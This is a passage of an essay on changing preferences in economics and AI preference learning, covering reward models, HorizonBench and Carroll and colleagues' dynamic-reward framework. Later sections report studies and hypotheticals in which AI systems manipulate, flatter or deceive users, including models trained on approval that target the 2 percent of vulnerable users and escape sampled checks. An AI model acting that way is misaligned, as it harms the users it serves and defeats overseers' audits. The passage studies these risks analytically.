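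Many theorists doubted that the result held for more than two goods. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) showed that such steps never lead round in a circle if and only if preferences are adaptive, meaning roughly that people lean towards what they are used to. Someone who always tires of what they have doesn't meet this condition. They prefer the mountains when they live by the sea and the sea when they live in the mountains, so the steps go round in a circle and neither place is better.

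The trouble with the method is that a person can reach almost any outcome by small enough steps. A heroin user may see each increase in dose as an improvement at the time. Someone who would refuse the whole change at the start may accept every step of it, and it is not obvious why their opinion at the end should count for more than their opinion at the start.

Jon Elster, whose 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, objected to adaptive preferences for the same reason that von Weizsäcker relied on them. Suppose the concert hall closes permanently and the listener later stops caring about music. By the old taste, the closure cut their score from 4.47 to 3.16. By the new taste it did no harm, because 10 hours of other things score 3.16 and the old even split scores only 2.24. Elster held that a want is a poor guide to someone's welfare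 if they have unknowingly adjusted it to fit what is available. But people acquire most of their wants without noticing. Marshall's concertgoer did not decide to love music more, and hardly anyone would refuse to count his new enjoyment for that reason.

The economist David George looked instead at what people want to want. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette and wish they did not. In his 2001 book *Preference Pollution*, George argued that markets fail here because people can buy goods but not the desires they would prefer to have, while advertisers profit from giving them desires they would rather be without. Such advertising is close to Becker and Murphy's advertisement that people would pay to avoid. George's test settles the music example if the listener has a view about their own taste and would, for instance, be pleased to become a music lover. But people's views about their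 desires can also change under pressure. Someone ashamed of liking sentimental songs may only have absorbed a friend's snobbery.

Douglas Bernheim and three co-authors proposed in 2021 that people partly choose their preferences by adopting ways of looking at the world, judging the results by both their current outlook and the one they expect to have. In a simplified version, the listener would take a weighted average of the new taste's 4.47 and the old taste's 3.35. The average exceeds 3.54 once the new taste gets more than about a sixth of the weight. If we halve the new taste's scores, no weight is enough. The proposal may describe how people decide whether to take up opera, but an outsider who wants to judge their welfare still needs a common scale for the two tastes.

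### Whether fixed tastes keep officials in check

Defenders of fixed tastes can answer that these difficulties are a reason to keep the convention. An official who can say that advertising has corrupted people's tastes can overrule any choice they make, and no evidence will prove the official wrong. Under the convention, the official has to point to something others can check, like a false belief or a harm to other people. The extreme case is Stigler and Becker's heroin user, who foresees the damage and is worse off if somebody stops him.

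This is a good argument against careless talk of corrupted tastes, but a weaker reason for economists to assume that tastes never change. An official who may not say that the listener has bad taste can still say that the listener overrates music, which is also hard to check. That assumption also leaves the listener less protected against sellers. An economist who credits the extra hours to skill records a benefit worth 3.75 hours a week, even if a record company spent heavily to change what the listener likes and the result is a loss when judged by the old taste.

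Accepting that tastes change also does not commit anyone to overruling people. In a later book, von Weizsäcker lets preferences change but still treats individuals as the judges of their own good. Quiggin's tax on billboards falls on the advertiser and leaves passers-by free to buy whatever they like. In the handbag example, an official can object to the campaign without deciding which taste is right, because the campaign is bad by the standard of either one.

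The listener remains a harder case. If a false review caused the extra hours, someone can publish a correction and let the listener decide again. But if the listener has come to like music more, there is nothing to correct, and an official who wanted to bring them back to two hours could appeal only to a taste the listener no longer has.

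## How AI systems that learn preferences treat change

A preference learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour and acts on the result. A music streaming service that picks songs for its listeners is one example. Chatbots are preference learners too, since companies train them on people's judgments of their replies. Most such systems treat what a person wants as fixed, as Stigler and Becker did. Designers usually adopt this assumption along with the mathematics they use, rather than arguing for it.

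### From choices to a reward function

An AI system that learns preferences represents what a person wants with a reward function, which gives each outcome a numerical score and plays the same role as a utility function in economics. The system then looks for the actions that lead to the highest total score.

AI systems can learn preferences from comparisons or behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, people read two replies to the same request and mark the better one. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program searches for a reward function that would make someone's recorded actions sensible.

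People don't always pick what they like best, so the program also needs a model of noisy choice. The most common one in AI research, according to Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a formula in physics:

probability of choosing *c* ∝ exp(β × R(*c*))

R is the reward, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the option with the highest reward. With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons:

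probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [R(A) − R(B)]))

If β is 1 and the listener picks Bach over a pop ballad 73 times out of 100, the reward for Bach is higher by ln(73/27), or about 1. Training a chatbot works the same way on a larger scale. A neural network computes the reward R, and the program adjusts the network until the formula fits many thousands of comparisons. The network can then score replies that nobody has rated.

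Choice data can't fully determine a person's preferences, however much of it there is. Choices depend only on the product of β and R, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves them unchanged. Reversing the sign of both also leaves them unchanged, so choices alone can't distinguish someone who reliably picks what they like from someone who reliably picks what they hate. Tan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out the second reading. Engineers rule it out by assuming that β is positive.

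### Where a change goes when the function is fixed

Suppose the listener compares Bach with the ballad 100 times over a year, and picks Bach in 10 of the first 50 comparisons and 40 of the last 50. Fitted separately, the two halves put Bach's reward 1.39 below the ballad's and then 1.39 above it. A single fixed reward function fitted to all 100 comparisons gives both pieces the same reward, because the listener picked each one 50 times. The system then treats the listener as indifferent between the two pieces and the change in taste as random noise.

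The order of the choices is evidence against this reading, because noise would not depend on the date. A model with one reward gap for the first 50 answers and another for the last 50 makes the listener's answers over 200 million times more probable than a model with a single fixed gap does. But the standard fit ignores the dates of the comparisons, so the change goes unnoticed unless someone checks for it separately.

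An engineer who looks for change can still keep the reward function fixed. One way is to record the change in the state, which is whatever the system records about the situation. If the state includes the hours of Bach heard so far, a fixed function can give Bach a higher reward as the hours add up. Another way is to attribute the change to beliefs, by supposing that the listener always wanted what Bach offers but underestimated how much of it the music had. Either version can fit the 100 answers as well as a changed reward function does.

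Ordinary reward learning does not separate a person's preferences from the other things that affect their choices. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that a program that assumes noisy but well-informed choice will infer from people's clicks that they like clickbait, and from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose. They therefore use the term "cognitive state" for preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how a person evaluates an outcome. They agree with Stigler and Becker that it seems strange to say a person's reward has changed when the person has only learned a fact or eaten breakfast. But they doubt that anyone can reliably separate such influences from preferences, so in practice a learned reward function will contain all of them.

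### One reward function for many raters

Companies usually fit one reward function to many people's judgments. This matches one half of the 1977 thesis, that tastes are similar among people. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that this treats disagreement as noise. In her example, 60 percent of raters prefer a direct answer and 40 percent prefer one with caveats. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward gap of about 0.4 in favour of directness. A chatbot that maximises the reward will always be direct, so 40 percent of raters get the answer they like less.

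Gârbacea notes that experts want technical depth while novices want plain language. An economist following Stigler and Becker (1977) would say that both want to understand the subject but differ in their capital, since the expert's training makes the technical version easier to follow. A reward function fitted to everyone cannot account for that training unless the request mentions it.

Gârbacea's remedy is to model each user's preferences separately. An engineer can store a short numerical profile for each person, attach a small trainable module to the shared network, or put the person's past conversations into the prompt. Some designs split the reward into a universal part and a personal part, much as Becker separated a common extended utility function from each person's stocks of capital. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 percent over unpersonalised models on the LaMP benchmark.

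Personalisation allows for differences between people, but it can easily still treat each person's tastes as fixed. A service that fits one fixed function per listener would average their tastes from the first half of the year with those from the second. Gârbacea likewise observes that a static reward model can't adapt as a novice becomes an expert.

### A person who is still learning, or mistaken

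A few models deliberately attribute changes in choices to changes in beliefs. In the assistive multi-armed bandit (Chan et al., 2019), a person chooses repeatedly among options and learns how rewarding each one is by trying it. A robot that sees the choices but not the rewards has to help the person. The robot should not treat an early choice as a settled preference, because the person may have been experimenting. For the listener, the model would give the later choices of Bach more weight than the earlier choices of the ballad.

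This is a mathematical version of the discovery account of acquired tastes, and it has the same weakness. If the listener's taste really changed over the year, the robot will still conclude that Bach was the better choice all along and that the ballads were a mistake. Like other accounts based on learning, it also has trouble explaining why someone would return to ballads after six months of Bach.

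Other models correct for people's errors. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman showed how to infer preferences from people who hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. Their program can infer that someone who walks across town to a café that closed last month wanted coffee and didn't know it had closed. A model that doesn't allow for false beliefs might infer that the person likes the walk.

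The corrections depend on a list of biases, and Tan and colleagues warn that a program will draw wrong conclusions about what people want if the list omits an important one. Other researchers have proposed learning the biases and the rewards together, but this again allows the reversed reading, in which the person does the opposite of what they prefer. Bradley's complaint that such assumptions about belief may be ad hoc applies here too.

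### Preferences that change in HorizonBench

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots keep up when users' preferences change. Real conversations don't record when or why someone's preferences changed, so the researchers wrote a program that gives each of 360 simulated users a set of preferences, with links between related ones, and then generates about six months of conversation from them. The average history is roughly as long as a 400-page book.

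In the program, a life event has a 15 percent chance of changing a user's preferences. When it does, a language model writes the event and new values for two to five linked preferences. The user mentions the event in conversation but not the new preferences. One simulated user, who runs a restaurant, wants soothing stories after a breakup in September. By November, after a fire at the restaurant and a heritage award, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, just before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt", and the chatbot must choose among five replies. The correct reply is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong ones is a story.

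To set the rate of change, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of the experiences that took place, two to five of the ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

That figure depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 69.6 percent for changes of at least one point and falling to 6.6 percent for changes of at least four. The main estimate also leaves out events that participants cancelled, which would have shown how much ratings change when no event takes place. Most participants were under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training.

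Each of the 25 models in the main test read the user's whole history before choosing a reply:

| Result on 4,245 questions | Value |
|---|---|
| Best model (Claude Opus 4.5) | 52.8% correct |
| Average, preference unchanged | 27.9% correct |
| Average, preference changed | 25.1% correct |
| Wrong answers that used the outdated preference | 29.2% (25% if errors were spread evenly) |

Ten models scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing, which is less surprising given that Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. All 25 models show a gap between changed and unchanged preferences, but it is small. Most of the difficulty is in finding the relevant preference at all.

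A smaller experiment gives better evidence that models fail to infer a change. Li and colleagues asked two of the newest models 200 questions about changed preferences, giving them only the relevant conversations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 27 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 58 percent, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores to 49 and 69 percent. People could usually infer the change. In a separate check on 60 questions, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference 87 percent of the time, but their task was easier because they knew the old preference and which event to consider.

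Li and colleagues cite Stigler and Becker as one of two economic treatments of changing preferences, but their program departs from the 1977 account by assigning the restaurant owner a new preference. Stigler and Becker could reply that she wanted to feel steady in both September and December, and that a plan now steadies her as a story used to. The benchmark can't rule this out because it records her preferences over kinds of reply, which are closer to market goods than to commodities.

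### The dynamic-reward model

HorizonBench tests whether a system can identify what the user prefers now. A system that can do this still has to determine whether the current preference should count for more than the previous one, especially if the system helped cause the change. Carroll and colleagues built a model for this problem.

They started from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a decision problem in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* that gives the probability of the next state, and one reward function *R*. A dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP) has five parts:

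⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, {*R*_θ}⟩

Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each state θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, and two of these functions may score the same event differently. The transition rule becomes *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), so the person's next cognitive state can depend on the AI's action *a* as well as on the present situation.

The music example fits this form. Suppose a service decides whether the listener hears 2 or 5 hours of music a week, and a week at 5 hours permanently gives the listener the new, keener taste. Using the earlier scores, welfare is higher with 2 hours every week under the old taste (3.54 against 3.35) and with 5 under the new taste (4.47 against 4.24). Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

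To get a recommendation out of the model, somebody has to choose an objective, *U*(ξ), which scores the whole record ξ of situations, cognitive states and actions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight. Over two weeks, three of them treat the listener as follows:

| Whose reward function scores each week | 2 hours both weeks | 5 hours both weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The listener's at the start | 7.07 | 6.71 |
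| The listener's at the time | 7.07 | 7.83 |
| The listener's at the end | 7.07 | 8.94 |

The objectives in the last two rows give the service a reason to change the listener's taste. The middle row's objective also adds scores from different tastes, so its recommendation depends on how each taste's scores are scaled. If we halve every score of the new taste, the plan with 5 hours falls to 5.59 and the recommendation flips.

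### Rewriting a changing reward as a fixed one

Carroll and colleagues show that once someone has chosen an objective, any problem with changing rewards can be rewritten as an ordinary one with a fixed reward function, though the state may have to include the history.

For the middle row of the table, adding the listener's taste to the state is enough. The reward for 5 hours is then 3.35 in one state and 4.47 in the other, so a single reward function gives both values. For the last row, the reward for the first week depends on what the listener wants after the second, so the state must also record how many hours the listener heard in the first week. In general, the state can be the complete record so far, and the reward can be zero at every step until the last, when it equals *U*(ξ). The total reward is then *U*(ξ), so the best plan for the fixed-reward problem is also best for the original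 one.

Becker's extended utility function uses the same device, with stocks of capital in place of the full history. If the stocks grow by a stated rule, the model can fail a test, as in the example of the concert hall that closes for a year. No observed behavior can contradict a model whose state contains the entire history, or one whose utility function includes the date.

The two rewritings also differ in what they preserve. The economist's version has to reproduce the choices the person makes each year, so the economist never has to decide which year's taste should count. The designer of an AI system has to say what the system should do over the years in which the person changes. Somebody must therefore decide which taste counts before anyone can write down the fixed function, and the function then contains that decision.

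Carroll and colleagues consider the suggestion that one could avoid changing rewards by including θ in the state from the start. They think this either chooses the middle row of the table without saying so or leaves the choice of objective open. Including preferences in the state is a natural way to write the problem. In HorizonBench, for example, Li and colleagues write the user's reward for a reply *r* in a context *x* as *R*(*x*, *r*; *u*ₜ), where *u*ₜ is the user's state at conversation *t*. *R* never changes, and a new preference is a new value of *u*. Yet they conclude that a user's reward changes as the user's preferences change, which is also consistent with the formula.

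### Whether it is the same convention

AI systems that learn preferences usually assume, as Stigler and Becker did in 1977, that the preference function is fixed and that something else explains new behaviour. But the systems' version of this assumption is stronger and less disciplined than Stigler and Becker's.

Stigler and Becker held only tastes for commodities fixed and let the ranking of purchases change. Most reward functions rank things at the level of purchases, such as songs, videos and replies. A fixed reward function over songs therefore rules out changes in ranking that Stigler and Becker allowed.

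The convention of stable tastes also led economists to look for the cause of a change in behavior. A learner with a noisy-choice model can instead attribute the change to β, so nobody has to ask why the listener's answers in the second half of the year differ from those in the first.

Some engineers do ask why a person is listening to more music, and they have an advantage over economists because they can change what a music service does and observe the result. If they suspect that a false review caused the extra hours, they can show the listener a correction and see whether the hours fall. This would distinguish a mistaken belief from a new liking or a new skill, but not the last two from each other.

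A wrong assumption about preferences is more harmful when a system acts on it. An economist who credits a listener's extra hours of music to skill may misjudge the listener's welfare, but the mistake doesn't change what the listener hears. A system that learns preferences uses its assumption to choose what the listener hears next. Carroll and colleagues discuss Stigler and Becker and accept their warning against needless complexity, but they think the effects of AI systems on people are too important to leave out of the model.

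Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a simple case of such an effect. A person's values follow changing circumstances, while a personal assistant updates its record of those values and pulls the person towards the record. Leaving out friends and random exploration, their equations imply that when circumstances change at a steady rate, the person's values trail behind by

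(*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ)

Here *v* is the speed at which circumstances change, *w* is how quickly the person learns from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is the rate at which it updates its record. If α and λ are both 0.1, the assistant doubles the lag. If λ is only 0.01, the lag is eleven times as large as without the assistant, and as λ approaches zero the lag grows without limit. A fixed reward function is the case where λ is zero. Tomašev and colleagues assume the pull instead of measuring it, so the result shows what would follow if assistants influenced people this way. The assistant in their model has no goals of its own, and the extra lag comes entirely from its outdated record.

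Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the assumption of a fixed preference function altogether. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through goals and identity to abstract values, and say that every layer changes, partly through the use of AI systems. They argue that designers should control how an AI system influences the path of a person's preferences, and keep it to one the person would endorse on reflection. This approach gives up the convention of stable tastes, but it needs a standard for good paths. Using endorsement on reflection as that standard raises the old problem of whether the earlier or the later self does the reflecting.

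### Fixed rewards over short interactions

A fixed reward function is much easier to defend for a short task. Someone who asks for a translation of a letter will have the same taste in translations two minutes later. If they change their mind about the tone, they can say so, and the system can treat the new request as part of the state.

There is also a statistical reason to keep the reward function fixed. With 100 comparisons between two equally liked pieces and β set to 1, the estimate of the reward gap has a standard error of 0.2. If those comparisons are spread evenly over 20 weeks and the reward may change every week, each weekly estimate uses only five comparisons and has a standard error of about 0.9. A learner that lets rewards vary freely would mostly record random noise as changes of taste, which is a version of Stigler and Becker's complaint about endless degrees of freedom. A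 sensible compromise is to let the reward drift slowly, but the engineer then has to choose the rate of drift.

Tan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything they care about on one scale. They object to using reward functions for assistants with a broad role in someone's life, because this treats the person's preferences as static, complete, and independent of context and other people. They argue that such assistants should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people affected.

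This avoids deciding which reward function is the true one, but it does not remove the conflict between earlier and later wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. A good assistant would presumably remind her of the first instruction, but people could still disagree about whether it should then place the order.

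## What a fixed-preference model hides about manipulation

Alice may have changed her own mind about the burger, or her assistant may have changed it for her. In a second version of the example, Carroll and colleagues suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and that it learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up content, eating fast food without guilt, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

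### What counts as manipulation

Many people would say that the assistant manipulated Alice, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three kinds of definition. On the first, manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason. On the second, it tricks the person into a mistake, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. On the third, it is pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who write about online manipulation, require the influence to be hidden, which would exclude most nagging.

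Manipulation here means influence on what someone believes or wants that works by misleading or bypassing their judgement. An economist who keeps tastes fixed can explain the harm in some kinds of influence more easily than in others. Nagging makes refusing more unpleasant, and a false belief is a mistake about what something will deliver, so both can count as harms even if nobody's tastes change. Influence that bypasses reasoning and leaves the person wanting something new is harder to count as a harm.

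Carroll and colleagues use the broader idea of influence. A system influences a person if the person's reward functions develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition covers good teaching and swindling, as well as unintended side effects.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone at each step. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and then leaving him alone returns him to his original view. Under his original view, each showing is worth −100 and each step of being left alone is worth 10. Under his altered view, a showing is worth 100 and being left alone is worth −100.

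Over five steps, the totals depend on which view does the scoring:

| Whose view scores each step | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 50 | −500 |
| Bob's at the time | 50 | 300 |
| Bob's at the end | 50 | 500 |

In the middle row, the first showing gives a reward of −100 and each of the next four gives 100. Showing conspiracy theories yields a lower total than the alternative over one step (−100 against 10) or two (0 against 20), but a higher one over three (100 against 30). So a system that adds up rewards as Bob feels them, and plans at least three steps ahead, will keep showing them, because his original objection counts only once and his later approval counts at every step after that.

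Bob could object more strongly at the start, but this would only delay the result. If the first showing carried a penalty of 1,000, the system would still gain from it over 13 steps. Carroll and colleagues add that if the original Bob may exaggerate his objection to get his way, the altered Bob should be allowed to exaggerate his approval, and neither would have a reason to stop.

They also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't change back after switching. If the system can earn more per step on average after changing the person than it ever could without doing so, its best plan over a long enough period is to change the person.

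Designers might respond by making the system plan only one step ahead. That would protect Bob if he starts with his original view, but it would make the system more likely to recommend clickbait. Clickbait pleases people at first and then disillusions them about everything else the system recommends, and a system that plans one step ahead doesn't account for that later effect. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. If a recommender picks each video to maximise predicted watch time for the whole session, and engineers keep retraining it on the results, it can end up behaving like a long-term planner.

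Adding up rewards as people feel them can favor a course of action that the person would reject at every stage. Suppose someone in an ordinary mood scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. The influence puts them in a mood in which they score these at 25 and 20. In either mood, they would rather be left alone. But over five steps, leaving them alone gives a total of 25, while influencing them four times and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85. A system that maximizes the total would therefore keep them in the mood that produces high scores.

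### Scoring by the original view

A system that scores everything by Bob's original view leaves him alone, which seems right. But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his reward function. The system now shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he drifts back to a more ordinary outlook, it pushes him into conspiracy theories again, even though he now objects. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because by then Bob will say he wants to stay as he is.

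They give the more ordinary example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought when the system learns his preferences. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

Scoring outcomes by a person's original view can also give a system a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. If his assistant pushes him into poetry, he will come to dislike the life. An assistant scored by his original view should push him into it and keep him there, even though each step is worth −10 by the view he then holds.

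### The same numbers with a personal trainer

Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out, which energises her. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Her scores are the same as Bob's, and the nudge changes her just as the conspiracy theories change him.

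Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana. No rule based only on the rewards and how they change can do both, because the two problems are mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right behaviour.

The judgment about Diana is less certain than the one about Bob. She has said that she doesn't want nudges when she is tired, and a trainer that ignores this may be paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues rate leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. But their argument only requires that the right answer could differ between the two cases.

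A designer could reply that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are usually false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions. They answer that designers can't list everything that matters morally in an open-ended setting such as social media, so a system may well learn similar rewards for cases that people judge differently.

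### Eight objectives

Three of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare are in Bob's table. The other five are:

- **Natural shifts:** score by the views the person would have held if the system had done nothing.
- **Constrained:** score by the view at the time, but allow only plans that leave the person's views to develop as they would have without the system.
- **Myopic:** score by the current view and look only one step ahead.
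- **Privileged:** score everything by one view that the designer has chosen as the correct one.
- **Unanimous improvement:** allow only plans that every view the person could come to hold rates at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these, choose one that no other allowed plan beats by some view without being worse by another.

The table shows what each recommends when Bob starts with his original view, Diana starts tired and Derek starts out ambitious:

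| Objective | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| View at the start | leave alone | leave alone | push |
| View at the time | push | nudge | leave alone |
| View at the end | push | nudge | push, then stop at the last step |
| Natural shifts | leave alone | leave alone | push |
| Constrained | leave alone | leave alone | leave alone |
| Myopic | leave alone | leave alone | push |
| Privileged | depends on the view chosen | depends on the view chosen | depends on the view chosen |
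| Unanimous improvement | leave alone | leave alone | leave alone |

Of the objectives in the table, only the privileged one can both protect Bob and nudge Diana, and only if the designer chooses a different kind of view for each of them. In that case the moral judgement comes from the designer rather than from the objective.

The constrained and unanimous rules avoid all the bad pushes, but only by doing nothing in all three cases. In other cases, the unanimous rule can recommend action. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would prefer either career to staying stuck, so the system may encourage either one. The rule resembles the cautious test in welfare economics that approves a change only if the old and new tastes both favour it, and it gives no verdict in the same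 kinds of case.

### What the convention catches

A model with fixed tastes can detect some manipulation if it represents beliefs separately from wants. Such a model counts the false review as harmful if it values the listener's hours by the true quality of the music. Carroll and colleagues describe this approach, which scores outcomes as the person would with correct beliefs, so deceiving the person does not raise a system's score. A system that scores outcomes by the listener's enthusiasm would count the deception as good service.

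This also gives a defender of fixed tastes a good way to distinguish Bob from Diana. Bob presumably wants to believe what is true, and conspiracy theories give him false beliefs. Diana learns nothing false from her trainer. So the defender can condemn the influence on Bob and accept the influence on Diana without supposing that either person's tastes changed.

But it can't do the same if we replace the conspiracy theories with a phone game. Suppose Bob thinks such games are a waste of time, but the system keeps offering him one until he plays for four hours every evening and would be annoyed to lose it. He knows what the game is and how long he spends on it, so he has no false belief to correct. An economist following Stigler and Becker would say that he has built up consumption capital, and that an hour of the game now gives him more of something he always wanted. The system's records would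 show only that it had served him better.

The same can happen with attention, mood and attachment. A feed can make a topic more noticeable without showing anything untrue. It can keep someone in a mood in which they give high ratings, as in the example with scores of 20 and 25. A companion chatbot may become more valuable to a user simply because they have grown attached to it. A fixed reward function can record each of these changes as a new state in which the service is worth more. That may be correct, since people also grow attached to friends and learn to enjoy chess by playing it, but the system's score would be the same even if the service were not really worth more.

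A system that reads behaviour may also miss an objection the person already has. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommender systems frustrate people's second-order desires, meaning the desires they want to have, because they rely on uninformative behavioural signals. Brown gives a simplified formula for ranking posts:

value = 1 × chance of a like + 3 × chance of a comment + 10 × chance of a share + 4 × expected viewing time, minus penalties for fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait

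Suppose a user wants to stop arguing about politics and take up pottery. A political quarrel has a 5 percent chance of a like, a 20 percent chance of a comment and a 5 percent chance of a share, with half a minute of viewing time. It scores 0.05 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.15. A pottery lesson has a 20 percent chance of a like, a 2 percent chance of a comment and a 2 percent chance of a share, with 0.3 minutes of viewing time. It scores 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.66. The formula has no term for the user's wish to stop, and it ranks the quarrel first. If the user joins in, the system has more evidence that they like quarrels.

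### Whether harm needs a fixed standard

Defenders of the convention can reply that calling any of this harmful requires something fixed to compare it with. If all of Bob's preferences may change and each new set is as good as the last, there is no basis for calling his four hours a night a loss. People who object to the game seem to assume a stable Bob who doesn't want to play it.

This is right about the need for a standard, but the convention's fixed function is the wrong one. Becker's extended utility function already includes the effects of Bob's past on what he enjoys. After months of play, it measures his satisfaction at that point, so it can't be used to criticise the process that produced that satisfaction. The objection to the game comes from the taste Bob had before he played. We can hold that taste fixed as the standard while accepting that Bob no longer has it.

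A model that assumes Bob's tastes never changed can't represent the complaint that they did change and that he is worse off by his old ones. The dynamic-reward model can represent this complaint, but it doesn't settle which preferences to judge by. Using Bob's old preferences is reasonable for the phone game, but using Charlie's would keep him in his unhealthy patterns of thought.

### Systems trained on approval

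Chatbot training can reward this kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual method to scoring by the rater's final view, because raters judge each reply after it has had a chance to influence them. Unless developers take precautions, a reply can earn a better rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models directly on approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training and automatic filtering of bad replies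 helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

Language models played the users, so the experiment shows what such training rewards, not how often systems manipulate real people. Because of the targeting, someone who checks a system by sampling its conversations can miss the manipulation. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 users has about a 36 percent chance of including none of them.

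OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Experiments with real people suggest that this kind of flattery affects them and that they like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, flattering replies left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing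 to repair the relationship. Participants still rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The study measured intentions after a brief exchange, and those intentions may fade. Much of the effect also seems to be on belief, since participants became surer that they were right. In a fixed-preference model, that could in principle count as a loss, but someone would first have to establish who was in the right. A developer who looked only at the ratings would conclude that flattery is an improvement.

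*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) describes randomised trials with 3,532 people that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. With repeated use, people found relationship-seeking chatbots less appealing, but they showed more signs of attachment and a greater intention to seek AI companionship. A month of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health.

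Stigler and Becker's heroin user also gets less from each dose while using more, so the stable-tastes convention can describe this pattern without any change in taste. But a company would notice the pattern only if it measured enjoyment separately from use. If it measured only how often people came back, it would conclude that the chatbot was getting better.

### Comparing people with what would have happened anyway

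One way to identify harmful influence is to compare how a person develops with the system to how they would have developed without it. This avoids having to decide which of the person's views is correct, but someone must still define "without the system". For a personal trainer, it could mean staying silent, but a video service has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as equivalent to doing nothing, because a feed ranked by readers' votes would probably show it, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

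The comparison also assumes that the person would have developed acceptably if left alone. Kanwal and Tran point out that this is a poor assumption when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Diana's evening on the sofa is a mild case. For educational systems, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the student with one taught by a human tutor instead of one left alone. Designers then measure whether the system influences the student more than a good tutor would, rather than whether it influences the student at all.

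Kanwal and Tran propose two limits based on this comparison. At each step, the system measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under its plan and under the baseline. The distance must not exceed a maximum at any step, and the sum of these distances over the whole period must stay within a budget.

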